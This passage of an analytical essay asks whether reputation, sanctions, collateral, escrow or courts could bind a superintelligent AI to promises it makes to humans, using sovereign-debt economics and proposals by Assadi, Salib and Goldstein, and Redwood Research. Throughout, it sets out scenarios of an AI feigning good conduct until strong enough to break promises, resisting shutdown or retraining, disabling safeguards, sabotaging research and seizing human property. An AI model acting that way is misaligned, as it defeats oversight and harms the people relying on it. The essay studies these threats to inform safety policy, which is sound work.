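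People do sometimes generalise in this way. Healy (2007), in *Group Reputations, Stereotypes, and Cooperation in a Repeated Labor Market*, models a market in which people don't know whom they are dealing with but assume that the others resemble one another. This assumption is enough for cooperation to begin even when everyone knows that the market will close, and Healy's experiments broadly supported the prediction. However, those people generalised from one stranger to another, not from how someone treats a debt to how the same party would treat a mine.

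### A debtor whose character can change

A government that defaults may later give way to an honest one. *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018) models a country where honest and calculating governments take turns in office, and lenders can't see which kind is in power. The country's reputation is the probability lenders assign to its government being honest.

Honest governments in the model cannot default. A calculating government borrows just as an honest one would, to avoid giving itself away, and then defaults at a random time. This wipes out its debt and reduces its reputation to zero. The country faces no sanctions and can sell new bonds immediately, but only at a high interest rate.

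In one worked example, a calculating government has a 1 per cent chance each year of being replaced by an honest one, and an honest government has a 2 per cent chance of being replaced by a calculating one. The country's position depends on how long it has gone without defaulting.

| | Just after a default | After about 31 years without another |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government is honest, according to lenders | 0 | 100% |
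| Chance of default per year | about 14% | 2% |
| Interest rate | about 15% | 3% |
| Debt as a share of annual output | 0 | 80% |

The country has just under a 10 per cent chance of getting through those 31 years without defaulting again. Because most attempts fail, reaching full trust after a default takes almost 200 years on average.

A good reputation lets a calculating government borrow more at a lower rate, yet in this model it makes the government no better off. Such a government consumes about 0.3 per cent more than the country produces, whether the last default was a week ago or thirty years ago, and on balance it never repays anything. Honest governments make the repayments later, and eventually have to give up about 3 per cent of output. Lenders break even because some governments can't default, which is also how the model avoids Bulow and Rogoff's result. The model explains why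 lenders care about a country's record, but it gives little support to the idea that a calculating debtor repays to protect its reputation.

In the model, a country can recover its reputation because it might have a new government. If a superintelligence never changed its goals, and its partners knew that, one broken promise could destroy their trust permanently. It might build a successor and claim that this one would keep its promises, but its partners would have to decide whether to believe that.

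An AI's good behaviour would also be weaker evidence than a government's is in the model. There, 31 years without a default convinces lenders that a government isn't merely calculating, because a calculating one would hardly ever last that long. A calculating AI might keep every promise until it was strong enough to break the one that mattered, in which case humans would learn almost nothing from its record.

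### Which partners could an AI not afford to lose?

Spillover can protect humans only if the superintelligence has at least one other partner that it can't do without. That partner has to find out how the AI treats humans, see this as a warning about its own dealings with the AI, and be able to withdraw. It must also be strong enough that the AI can't seize what the partner supplies.

Suppose the AI would gain 100 by breaking its promise to humans, and its dealings with this partner bring it 8 a year from next year. At 5 per cent interest those dealings are worth 160, so the AI will keep its promise if the partner is at least 62.5 per cent likely to leave over a breach. Even if the partner is 90 per cent likely to find out, 70 per cent likely to see the breach as a warning and 90 per cent likely to act on that warning, the overall chance is only about 57 per cent, so the AI breaks its promise.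 If the AI could double its resources every year, as in Binder's estimate, the same dealings would be worth only 8 unless they also grew quickly.

The most plausible partners are other AIs. In Thompson's model, rival AIs help humans by giving them somewhere else to take their zinc. They could also help just by watching. Assadi proposes something close to this in *The case for AI property rights*. If AIs could own property and earn wages, they would come to depend on a system in which owners can expect to keep what they own. A group of AIs that seized everything humans had would undermine that system. Every other AI would wonder whether it was next and would have less reason to work or invest.

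Assadi's argument requires only that the AIs' dealings with one another stay valuable. Humans could produce nothing and live on rents and dividends. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, also argues for giving AIs property and the right to make contracts, but it relies on humans and AIs gaining from repeated small trades with each other. A self-sufficient AI might stop gaining from those trades.

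Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars excluding the federal share. They could make it legal by amending the constitution, and they would easily win a war. Assadi's main answer is that nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. The historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, though the country was also fighting a civil war.

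But an AI might take property only from humans, whereas the Bolsheviks took it from almost everyone who had any. The abolition of slavery in the United States eliminated a vast amount of what the law had treated as property, mostly without compensation. Factory owners in the North did not conclude that their own property would be taken next, because they could see why the law distinguished it from slavery. Other AIs might see an equally clear distinction between themselves and humans, however unjust it was.

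### Could AIs cut out humans alone?

In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, podcast host Daniel Filan objected to Assadi that if humans produce nothing, AIs could remove them from the property rights system and keep it for everyone who does produce. His reason was that property rights are useful because they give producers a reason to keep producing.

Assadi answers that most AIs will eventually become obsolete too. Weaker AIs may still be useful when humans no longer are, but one day they will also own property and have no work. They would therefore be unwise to help set a precedent for robbing those who are no longer useful. Even if the strongest AIs never become obsolete, they may employ weaker ones that will, and those might refuse to work for the same wages after seeing what happened to humans.

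Filan imagined strong AIs doing 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones 40 per cent. The strong AIs might then rob the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their own hardware first. He added that an economy may always need small, cheap systems for repetitive jobs, so anyone who killed them would have to build more. Whether the threat to destroy hardware would deter the strong AIs depends on how easily they could secure it, which both speakers left open.

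Assadi's argument depends on AI progress continuing for a long time, or at least on AIs expecting it to. An AI confident that it would always be upgraded would have no retirement to protect. Assadi suggests that humans might then be upgraded too, but Filan thinks this would be harder, because developers can design an AI to be upgraded and the human brain wasn't designed for it.

People who expect more capable AIs to arrive could spare pigs to set a good example, but most don't. Assadi thinks most people have never considered this, whereas AIs will certainly know that better AIs are coming. Another real difference is that humans, unlike pigs, can understand a trade and respect property. Still, Filan thought vegetarians were a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who have considered the idea.

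Assadi worried more about the objection that one AI may rob humans even if doing so is a mistake for every AI. The others would then have less reason to hold back. Filan suggested a 0.5 per cent chance that any given AI would do it. If there were a hundred AIs and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would do it is about 39 per cent. The others might police the offender, as the United States could have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

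Broken treaties with Native Americans are also the precedent in the If Anyone Builds It essay. Assadi accepts that the government broke its treaties with the Cherokees but argues that this was a mistake, because tribes further west then had less reason to negotiate and long wars followed. The breach did damage other relationships, but the risk of that damage did not prevent it. The United States lost the trust of other peoples whose land it wanted, but it kept the partners it needed, such as Britain, which went on buying American cotton.

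### What would the other AIs learn?

Another AI might learn only that the superintelligence breaks promises to those who can't retaliate. If that AI can retaliate, it has little reason to expect the superintelligence to break promises to it.

To see how much the partner's earlier opinion matters, suppose it considers three possibilities: the superintelligence keeps its word to everyone, keeps it only to those who can retaliate, or breaks it whenever it would gain by doing so. Breaking a promise to humans rules out the first possibility and leaves the relative odds of the other two unchanged. The starting figures below are invented.

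| | Superintelligence with a good name | Superintelligence with a poor name |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it keeps its word to everyone | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that it keeps its word only to the strong | 10% | 70% |
| Chance that it cheats anyone when it gains | 10% | 10% |
| A strong partner's fear of being cheated, before and after the breach | 10%, then 50% | 10%, then 12.5% |
| A weak partner's fear of being cheated, before and after the breach | 20%, then 100% | 80%, then 100% |

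If a superintelligence with a good reputation broke a promise to humans, it would lose a great deal of trust, even among strong partners. If it had a poor reputation, breaking the promise would hardly alarm strong partners, and weak partners would mostly have expected the worst already. Spillover to other relationships therefore protects humans best when other AIs believe that the superintelligence is probably honest. If they all assume that every AI is calculating, they learn little from a broken promise to humans.

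Weak partners, and strong ones that expect to become weak, have the most reason to fear that a superintelligence which cheats humans would cheat them too. That is why Assadi's argument relies on AIs that fear becoming obsolete. If thousands of AIs are copies of the same design and one of them cheats humans, partners could reasonably suspect them all, so the group would have a reason to restrain its members.

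The risk of losing other relationships won't deter a superintelligence if the other AIs take part, because a partner that receives a share of the stolen land learns nothing it didn't know when it agreed to help. Assadi doubts that AIs would naturally unite against humans, since most ways of dividing the world into two camps never lead to war, and mixed groups of humans and AIs might have more in common. But Assadi warns that AIs without rights will have an obvious shared cause.

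A superintelligence could also take only part of what humans own. Jefferson's plan for the Cherokees, as Assadi describes it, was to teach them modern farming so that they needed less land, and then to press them to give up most of the rest. Other AIs might tolerate a similar plan, or a heavy tax on human property, without fearing for their own property. Spillover could then keep humans from losing everything but do little to enforce the exact terms of a bargain.

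### Partners that can look inside

People use reputation to guess what someone will do from what they have done. An AI with a copy of its partner might be able to find out more directly, by testing the copy. Assadi told Filan that anyone thinking of starting a business with somebody would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether fraud occurred in any of them.

The partner would then know how the superintelligence treats the weak before it had done anything to humans. If the simulations showed that it cheated whenever it could do so safely, partners would take precautions at once, and they would trust it no less if it went on to cheat humans. If the simulations showed that it cheated only the weak, a strong partner could deal with it without worry. Inspection would help humans only if partners insisted on an AI that kept its word to everyone, and the superintelligence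 wanted their business enough to become that kind of AI.

Assadi doesn't expect inspection to replace reputation completely. Neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, so an AI couldn't prove what it will do by showing a partner its code or weights. Parties could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a weakness in it. As long as AIs have to judge one another partly by past behaviour, how an AI treats humans can raise or lower other AIs' trust in it.

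### An AI with no partners

If a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else, nobody is left to draw conclusions from how it treats humans. Assadi accepts this and writes that an AI able to kill humans and build its own advanced technology alone would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything". The same applies to a group of AIs that coordinates so well that its members have nothing to fear from one another.

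In the post, Assadi puts the chance that AI improves itself explosively through software alone at 5 to 10 per cent. In the interview, Assadi gave a similar figure for the risk of human extinction or enslavement if AIs have property rights, and said that much of that risk comes from the possibility of one fast-growing AI. Readers who think such an AI is more likely should expect less from spillover.

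The only partners left to such an AI might be civilisations too distant to contact. Assadi and Filan discuss whether two parties could cooperate without communicating, by each working out what the other would do. Assadi thinks they could if each knew enough to simulate the other, but not if they knew nothing about each other, because one can imagine a distant civilisation that wants anything, including to punish the cooperation. To protect humans, such a civilisation would have to care about promises to the weak and work out, without observing the AI, how it had treated humans.

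## What could take the place of reputation?

A debt that no court enforces is worth at most the present value of the sanctions for not repaying it. An AI that humans can't punish, and that has no other partners to lose, could therefore borrow nothing from them on a promise alone. But there will probably be a period when humans can still punish the AI. They might use that period to back its promise with something else, or to arrange the exchange so that they don't need a promise.

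### Paying what the threat is worth

In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff work out how much creditors can collect if they can hinder a country's trade but can't make it pay. The country produces goods that are worth more abroad than at home. If it ships them without its creditors' agreement, the creditors seize some of the cargo and force the rest onto roundabout routes. So whenever the country wants to export, it bargains with them over a payment to let the ships through. It may also promise later payments, but it can always reopen the bargain, and everyone knows this from the start.

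Suppose a year's exports are worth 100 abroad. The country won't pay more than it would lose by shipping without an agreement, or more than it would lose by using the goods at home. It can also leave the ships in port and haggle, which costs both sides time and lets the cargo rot. If the country discounts the future at a rate c a year, the banks discount it at a rate b, and the goods spoil at a rate s, haggling would give the banks a share of

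(c + s)/(c + b + 2s).

With rates of 10, 5 and 5 per cent, this is 15/25, or 60 per cent. The banks get the larger share because they lose less by waiting. The country pays the smallest of the three amounts.

| | Loss from sanctions | Loss from using the goods at home | Banks' share from haggling | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sanctions | 10 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Strong sanctions | 50 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
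| Strong sanctions, goods nearly useless at home | 80 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

Once the country owes more than it can be made to pay, the amount in the contract no longer affects what the debt is worth. In the top row it pays 10 a year, so at 5 per cent interest its debt is worth 200, whether it owes 300 or 3,000. Market prices showed similar gaps. In July 1987 the investment bank Salomon Brothers was bidding 55 cents for each dollar that Brazil's government owed, and 11 cents for each dollar that Peru's did. Bulow and Rogoff thought that forgiving 10 or 20 per cent of such debts would do the debtors little good, because they were unlikely to pay that part anyway.

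The creditors in the model never carry out their threat, since both sides do better by settling, but they must be willing to. If seizing cargo cost them more than it brought in, the country would know they were bluffing and pay nothing. Humans who threatened to cut off power to an AI that ran their hospitals might be in that position.

The model does rely on courts in one respect. Once the banks have taken a payment, a binding contract stops them from interfering with the shipment. An AI that paid humans to leave it alone might have only their promise to do so.

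Outsiders may end up paying too. Bulow and Rogoff point out that a trade dispute also hurts the country's trading partners, so the banks and the debtor can sometimes get taxpayers in the creditor countries to contribute to a settlement. An AI and its developer could similarly get the public to contribute if they were arguing over a service that everyone used.

### When the threat is fading

Bulow and Rogoff assume that sanctions stay equally strong for ever, but human power over an AI might not last. Suppose an AI does work worth 100 a year to it. Humans could destroy 40 of that value this year, 30 next year, then 20, then 10, and after that nothing. The AI has promised them 50 a year for ever. At 5 per cent interest, that promise would be worth 1,050 if the AI paid in full.

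| Year | What humans could spoil | Most the AI pays if its work can't wait | Most it pays if its work can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 17.7 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 5 onwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present value | | 95 | 43 |

If the work can't wait, the promise is worth about 95, or 9 per cent of what the AI promised. If the AI can postpone its work without loss, the promise is worth less than half of that, because each year of delay weakens the threat. Work worth 100 in the fifth year, when humans can no longer damage it, is worth about 82 today, so the AI would rather wait than give up more than 18 now. In this example, humans lose most of their bargaining power well before they lose their ability to do damage.

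Impatience would further weaken the humans' bargaining position. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, an unexpected rise in world interest rates can reduce what a heavily indebted country pays, because the banks become more eager to recover their money and lend it elsewhere. The laboratory in the If Anyone Builds It essay would be a very impatient creditor because it is racing a reckless competitor.

### Collateral, escrow and smaller steps

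Collateral can keep a lender out of debt renegotiations. Bulow and Rogoff mention that creditors who finance aircraft have been able to avoid them because they can take the aircraft. Humans could similarly hold some chips, money or energy that belonged to a young AI and return them only if it kept its promise. But somebody would have to guard this property after the AI became powerful, and an AI too strong to punish could take it back.

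If collateral destroyed itself when an AI broke its promise, humans would not need to be strong enough to defend it. In a footnote, *AI Rights for Human Safety* raises the possibility of a "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources that AIs value if they took over. The name comes from a Russian system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders were dead. Such a device could secure a promise as long as the AI would gain no more by breaking it than the device would destroy. Its builders would have to keep it working against an opponent who was better at engineering and could take as long as it liked to disable the device before breaking its promise. They would also have to be sure that it never went off by accident.

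In escrow, a third party holds the payment and releases it when both sides have done what they agreed. Before humans let an AI grow, they could ask it to place some of its resources with a trustee. A human trustee could not keep those resources from the AI once it had grown. Another AI might be strong enough, but it could also keep the resources for itself, so humans would be relying on its promise instead of the first AI's. This might still be an improvement if humans understood the trustee's goals better than the first AI's, or if several trustees could restrain one another.

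People who don't trust each other can also split a large exchange into small ones. If humans and an AI each have 100 to hand over and do it in ten equal steps, neither can lose more than 10 if the other stops. However, a known last step can prevent the whole exchange, just as a known final date prevents lending.

Freedom may also be hard to divide into ten equal parts. If the seventh step lets the AI escape human control, the AI has no reason to make its own seventh payment or any later one. It might even take back the first six. Knowledge is harder to take back than property, since humans who have learned how to cure a disease will still know how after the AI breaks its promise. But the AI could still kill them.

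### Could the AI pay before the balance of power shifts?

If the AI hands over everything it owes while humans are still stronger, nobody has to enforce the bargain later. How much it would have to hand over depends on what humans give up by waiting. *AI Rights for Human Safety* considers a war between humans and AIs that each side is equally likely to win and that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side would get 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent.

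Suppose humans expect their chance of winning to fall from 50 to 10 per cent. A later war would bring them only 8 per cent of all resources on average, and the AI would then have no reason to offer them much more. Without discounting, they lose up to 32 per cent of all resources by waiting, and the AI would have to give them that much in advance to make waiting worthwhile. Otherwise they have a reason to attack while they can. Scholars of international relations call this the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

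A young AI could rarely deliver its side of a bargain up front, because nearly everything it can offer lies in its future. It could hand over research results or help humans strengthen their defences, but it could not yet hand over a share of distant galaxies, and it could deliver a century of leaving humans alone only year by year.

The closest a superintelligence could come to guaranteeing its restraint in advance would be to let humans change its goals so that it would later want to leave them alone. No one would then have to enforce the bargain. But humans would need to know how to make this change and check that it had worked, and if they could do both reliably, they would have little need for a bargain.

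### Could contracts and courts do better?

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They start from the present, in which an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system will want to prevent this. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

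| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000, though each would get 3,000 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

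A treaty not to attack would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to sue in. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted is not reliable either. That right takes something from humans, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became a burden. It also works only for some payoffs. If an unanswered attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right would work. Humans would have to transfer at least 1,000 to make the AI obey, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

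One proposed remedy is a long series of small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, and a court would make either side pay if it broke the contract. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. The prospect of those gains gives the AI a reason not to attack, even though no court could punish it for a successful attack.

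The argument ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This understates the problem, because a discounted stream of payments can have a limited value however long it lasts. If the two sides traded once a year at 5 per cent interest, all their trades together would be worth 63, which would not make up for either side forgoing 5,000. The outcome therefore depends on how much they gain from trade each year. At 5 per cent interest, a year's trade must bring the AI about 5 per cent of what it could gain by attacking. For an AI that could double its resources every year, the share would be far higher.

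Salib and Goldstein argue for relying on law rather than reputation. They accept the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's finding that neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly can settle disputes through reputation and informal rules. But they expect formal law to matter more in an economy full of AIs, which would involve huge numbers of transactions between strangers. Law also directs the behaviour of many separate people. A judge who privately thought it wise to trade with AIs would still be unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if the AI was property under the statute.

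Another reason is that trade doesn't remove the danger completely. Even when both sides would gain most from trading, each would still attack if it expected the other to. A law that recognises AI contracts lets both sides know what to expect. Humans have to give something up to pass and obey such a law, so doing so is better evidence of their intentions than a friendly statement.

Property rights would also create collateral, because an AI with a bank account and enforceable contracts would have assets it could forfeit. A fine can't deter an AI that has nothing further to lose because it expects its owner to delete it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could recognise an AI's property and contracts only as long as the AI did not use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans.

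All of this depends on courts that can still make the AI obey. Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful systems, which are roughly as capable as humans but could be well above or below that level. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control but would take a real risk by fighting. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that humans consider for rights are already far stronger than this.

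Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to reach that point. It would have to defeat humans while losing almost nothing, before they could destroy their own resources, or have no use for anything humans could do. But the gains from trade could disappear sooner. Salib and Goldstein accept that if an AI is short of electricity, it may prefer to take the energy that humans need to survive. If it is short of chips instead, it can trade humans things it values less, because people don't need chips to live.

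A contract can support promises that fall due while courts still have power over the AI. If an AI grows rich through lawful trade and then becomes too strong for the police, a judgment against it is no easier to enforce than one against a foreign government, and possibly harder. By then it might own most of the property that was meant to serve as security.

### What changes when humans are the ones who owe?

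In most of the deals now proposed for early AI systems, the debtors are humans, who remain subject to courts. Redwood Research's proposal is for AIs with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through a successor. The developer would pay for such an AI's help through a foundation whose trustees have a duty to promote the AI's interests.

Most of this money would stay in escrow for years. Humans often can't tell at the time whether an AI has stopped sabotaging their research, but with better tools and good records they may be able to find out later. The trustees would then release the payment. The AI would have to trust the foundation more than the developer, and the law can put pressure on both. Escrow is more promising here than it was for a superintelligence's debts, because the trustee doesn't have to withstand anyone stronger than a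 court. But the law does not recognise an AI as a person, so someone would have to sue on its behalf if the trustees kept the money.

The delayed payment also gives the AI a reason to keep its side of the bargain, because it would probably never be paid if it helped another system seize power. The money humans owe therefore acts as collateral for the AI's good behaviour. Redwood Research describes the delayed payment as equity in a future that humans control.

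How well this works depends on the AI's alternatives. Suppose it values complete control of the future at 100 and what humans promise it at 5, and believes there is a 60 per cent chance that they will keep the promise. The deal is then worth 3 to it. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it will prefer the deal when its chance of taking over is below 3 per cent. If that chance were 50 per cent, humans would have to promise something it valued at more than 83. An AI that wanted only modest resources would be easier to satisfy, but one that wanted as much as possible would soon require more than humans were willing to give.

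That 60 per cent may be hard to achieve. Developers control what an AI remembers and sees, and they regularly test it in invented situations, so it has good reason to suspect that any offer is another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes several policies to make such offers easier to believe. A company could refuse to run tests that resemble real negotiations. It could also choose a phrase and never lie to an AI in any conversation that contains it. By default, the company would remove the phrase from outside users' messages so that they couldn't use it to make lies believable. Finally, if helping humans left an AI worse off, perhaps because someone had deceived it, the company would try to compensate it later. The company would need to save the model and its records so that investigators could work out how much compensation was due.

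These policies would help an AI recognise a sincere offer, but they would not force anyone to honour it. They depend in large part on the company's wish to be believed by later AIs, which is again a reputation contract and could fail for the reason Bulow and Rogoff gave. The payment falls due once humans have reached a stable future, perhaps with powerful AI systems they can trust. By then they may never need another bargain with a misaligned AI, so they may have little use for a good reputation among such systems. The foundation matters because it takes the money out of the company's hands before then.

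This arrangement can protect only what the company can give away. A company can donate its own money, but it can't commit later governments to share land or distant galaxies with an AI. An AI that wanted those things would have to trust people who never agreed to the deal.

Humans would also have to trust the AI to some extent. One copy of the AI might agree to a bargain that thousands of other copies would have to keep. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that all the copies know of it, though they might still break it. Humans would also have to trust any promise by the AI not to attempt a takeover.

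Both sides need less trust when humans can immediately check what they are buying. Redwood Research recommends paying an AI right away when it can show an immediate improvement in its behaviour, partly to build a record that later AIs can examine. That record would matter most for larger promises, because later AIs would have to decide whether to accept them before they could check that humans had kept them.

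## What does the history of default show about reputation and sanctions?

In 1841 and 1842, eight American states and the Territory of Florida stopped paying their debts. They had borrowed at home and abroad to build canals and railways and to set up banks. Their foreign creditors had almost no way to punish them. The Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution prevented those creditors from suing the states in federal court, and nobody could blockade Pennsylvania or cut off its trade without confronting the whole country. *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default* (English, 1996) uses the episode to test theories of why governments pay. Most of the defaulting states eventually repaid in full, and English concludes that they did so to keep access to capital markets.

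*Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, 2004) finds that five of the nine US states and territories that defaulted in the early 1840s repudiated at least part of what they owed.

| Defaulter | Debt in 1841, $ million | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 33.3 | Resumed interest in 1845 |
| Maryland | 15.2 | Resumed interest in 1848 |
| Illinois | 13.5 | Settled with its creditors by the 1850s |
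| Indiana | 12.8 | Resumed interest in the late 1840s |
| Louisiana | 24.0 | Never paid interest on $21 million of bank bonds |
| Mississippi | 7.0 | Repudiated $5 million of bank bonds in 1842 |
| Michigan | 5.6 | Repudiated $2.3 million and repaid the rest |
| Florida | 4.0 | In effect repudiated its bank bonds in 1842 |
| Arkansas | 2.7 | Repudiated most of its debt after the Civil War |

Most of the states repudiated at least some of their debt, but the four that never did went back to paying, and they owed about $75 million of the $118 million total. *Debt, Default, and Revenue Structure*, an earlier paper by the same three economists, counts four repudiators and three states that renegotiated substantially. That seems to leave only two that paid on the original terms.

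The states that did pay worked hard to raise the money. In Indiana the assessed value of land fell from $8.23 an acre in 1837 to $3.73 in 1842, and the state still raised its property tax to 0.4 per cent of value. Pennsylvania had no general property tax when it defaulted. It introduced one within months, and resumed paying interest once the yearly receipts had grown from $480,000 to $1.3 million.

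The repudiators fit the reputation story less well. All of them blamed a failed bank. Michigan repudiated only the bonds for which, it said, a bank had never handed over the money. Mississippi objected that its legislature had passed the law authorising the bonds once instead of twice, and that the bank had sold them too cheaply. Yet Mississippi's property tax alone could have covered the interest. Michigan's default was much easier to defend as excusable than Mississippi's.

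According to *Credible Commitments and Constitutional Constraints*, many of the defaulting states returned to capital markets fairly quickly and on favourable terms. Louisiana, for example, was borrowing for railways in the 1850s. One reason may be that eleven states wrote new constitutions between 1842 and 1852 that required them to raise taxes and get voters' approval whenever they issued bonds. Lenders who were reassured by those rules were relying more on the new law than on the states' repayment records.

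English's case is valuable because it rules out warships, embargoes and lawsuits in federal courts as reasons for repaying, though it can't rule out pride or the fear that default would damage a state's own economy. States with the same immunity did not always repay. After the Civil War, as *Default, Borrowing Costs, and Fiscal Constitutions* notes, every former Confederate state defaulted, and they repudiated much of their debt, even though they presumably wanted to borrow again too.

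Arkansas defaulted again in 1933, when interest took up nearly 30 per cent of its revenue. Ergungor (2016), in *Sovereign Default in the US*, uses the state archives to trace the dispute. The state offered to exchange about $146 million of old debts for new 3 per cent bonds payable over 25 years. Creditors refused, and after about seven months of negotiation the state gave in. It raised taxes and cut spending on health and education during the Depression, while senior creditors lost almost nothing. Ergungor attributes the settlement to informal pressure from creditors, but also finds that Arkansas's reputation suffered for a long time and that the state could not borrow again without federal help. The effects of sanctions and reputation can be hard to separate, even where no bankruptcy court has power over the debtor.

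### Do lenders remember?

Reputation gives governments a reason to repay only if lenders treat them differently according to how they have behaved. The political scientist Michael Tomz studied lending across three centuries and argues that lenders do this. In his theory, investors are wary of a first-time borrower and relax as it builds a record of repayment. A government's standing changes mainly when it surprises investors, for instance by paying through a crisis in which they expected it to default.

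*Bonds and Brands* gives a different account of early lending. Investors knew too little about distant governments to judge them, so they relied on the bank selling the bonds and paid more for bonds that a famous bank had underwritten. If this account is right, the reputation that mattered was largely the bank's.

Lindert and Morton wrote in 1989 that investors seemed to give "little attention to the past repayment record" of governments. Cruces and Trebesch (2011) quote this line in *Sovereign Defaults* and dispute it. Earlier studies, including Lindert and Morton's, had estimated that a default added no more than half a percentage point to a government's interest rate. Cruces and Trebesch suspected that the estimates were this low because the studies counted every default alike, whether creditors lost almost nothing or almost everything.

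They therefore calculated the creditors' loss, or haircut, in all 180 restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders from 1970 to 2010. The average haircut was 37 per cent, equivalent to swapping bonds worth 100 for new ones worth 63. They compared haircuts with the interest rates that 47 countries faced between 1993 and 2010, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for conditions in each year. When they recorded only whether a country had restructured, the effect disappeared after two years, as in the earlier work, but it lasted much longer when they used the size of the haircut. A haircut 22 percentage points larger went with interest rates about 1.5 points higher in the first year and still 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth.

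That penalty is noticeable but small compared with what the government gains. Suppose two governments each restructure $1 billion of debt, and one saves an extra $220 million by imposing a haircut 22 percentage points larger. If that government then owes $1 billion at the higher rates, it pays about $15 million more in the first year and about $48 million more over five years, which is just over a fifth of the extra savings.

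Larger haircuts also went with longer absences from the market. Countries that imposed losses below 30 per cent borrowed again after 2.3 years on average, while those that imposed losses of 30 per cent or more took 6.1 years. When the loss was above 60 per cent, more than half were still shut out ten years later. Bulow and Rogoff mention in their World Economic Forum article that Greece and Argentina hoped a bigger write-down would instead let them borrow heavily again sooner.

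But a large haircut may reflect trouble that would have put lenders off even if they had no memory of the default. *Sovereign Default, Debt Restructuring, and Recovery Rates* (Edwards 2015) examines 180 defaults and finds that countries hit by worse shocks imposed larger losses. This supports Grossman and Van Huyck's idea of excusable default, but it also means that the countries with the largest haircuts were often in the worst condition. Cruces and Trebesch tried to control for this with measures of growth, debt and political risk, but they say they can't be sure whether they observed punishment, reputation or neither.

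The newest study, *Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025), finds that defaulting governments waited a median of nine months for new private credit, compared with three to seven years in earlier estimates. About two thirds got some within a year, usually well before they had settled with their old creditors. The study uses confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds that 1,886 private foreign creditors provided to 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. Most earlier studies had only national totals. If a government borrows 20 from new banks while repaying 50 to old ones, the total falls by 30 and the country appears to have been unable to borrow.

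The patient country described earlier, with alternating good and bad years, would repay only if lenders would shut it out for about sixteen years after a default. Nine months of exclusion would not deter it from defaulting. Graf von Luckner and Horn find that standard models also can't explain actual levels of debt when exclusion is so short.

Default still reduces a country's access to credit in Graf von Luckner and Horn's data. More than half of a defaulter's private foreign creditors never lend to it again. New credit falls by 53 per cent on average, and by about 90 per cent in the fourth year, and takes more than a decade to recover. Much of what remains comes from lenders who specialise in countries in distress. Defaulters also pay somewhat more interest. Smaller loans at higher rates suggest that lenders pulled back, because if defaulters had simply wanted to borrow less, one would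 expect lenders to compete for their business and charge less. It is harder to establish whether lenders pulled back because of the broken promise, the country's prospects or the risk of lawsuits. Graf von Luckner and Horn explain the pattern with a model of reputation, which they offer as an illustration, not a test.

### Gunboats and customs houses

Before the First World War, creditors could sometimes call on a navy. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) covers the 43 defaults between 1870 and 1913. In twelve cases foreign powers used or threatened force, or took control of part of the country's finances. They used warships against Venezuela in 1902 and 1903, while foreign administrators supervised revenue in Egypt, Greece and Turkey, among others. Foreign financial control lasted a little over eleven years on average. In six more cases private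 creditors took over assets such as railways or public land. The other 25 defaults drew no sanction of either kind.

A government that defaulted ran a 28 per cent risk of what Mitchener and Weidenmier call supersanctions. Historians had dismissed these as rare because there were few of them, without comparing that number with the number of defaults. After a supersanction, the extra interest that investors demanded over safe bonds fell by about 8 percentage points, and countries spent far less time in default. Afterwards, only countries that had given up control of their finances for a long period could raise large new loans in London.

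These comparisons show that investors trusted a debtor more once foreigners were collecting its taxes. They are less useful for estimating how many governments paid because they feared gunboats. The great powers also usually intervened where they had strategic interests. Foreign administrators often reformed a country's finances as well as collecting its debts, so some of the fall in interest rates may reflect better tax collection.

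Some later loans wrote the sanction into the contract. *Lawsuits and Empire* (Ahmed, Alfaro and Maurer 2010) describes a 1926 loan to Costa Rica under which the United States would take over the country's internal tax collection if it defaulted. A loan to Honduras that year required, as security, a 3 per cent export tax that exporters paid by buying stamps. Such a debtor needed less of a reputation for repaying, because the lender had a claim on the tax revenue before the government could spend it.

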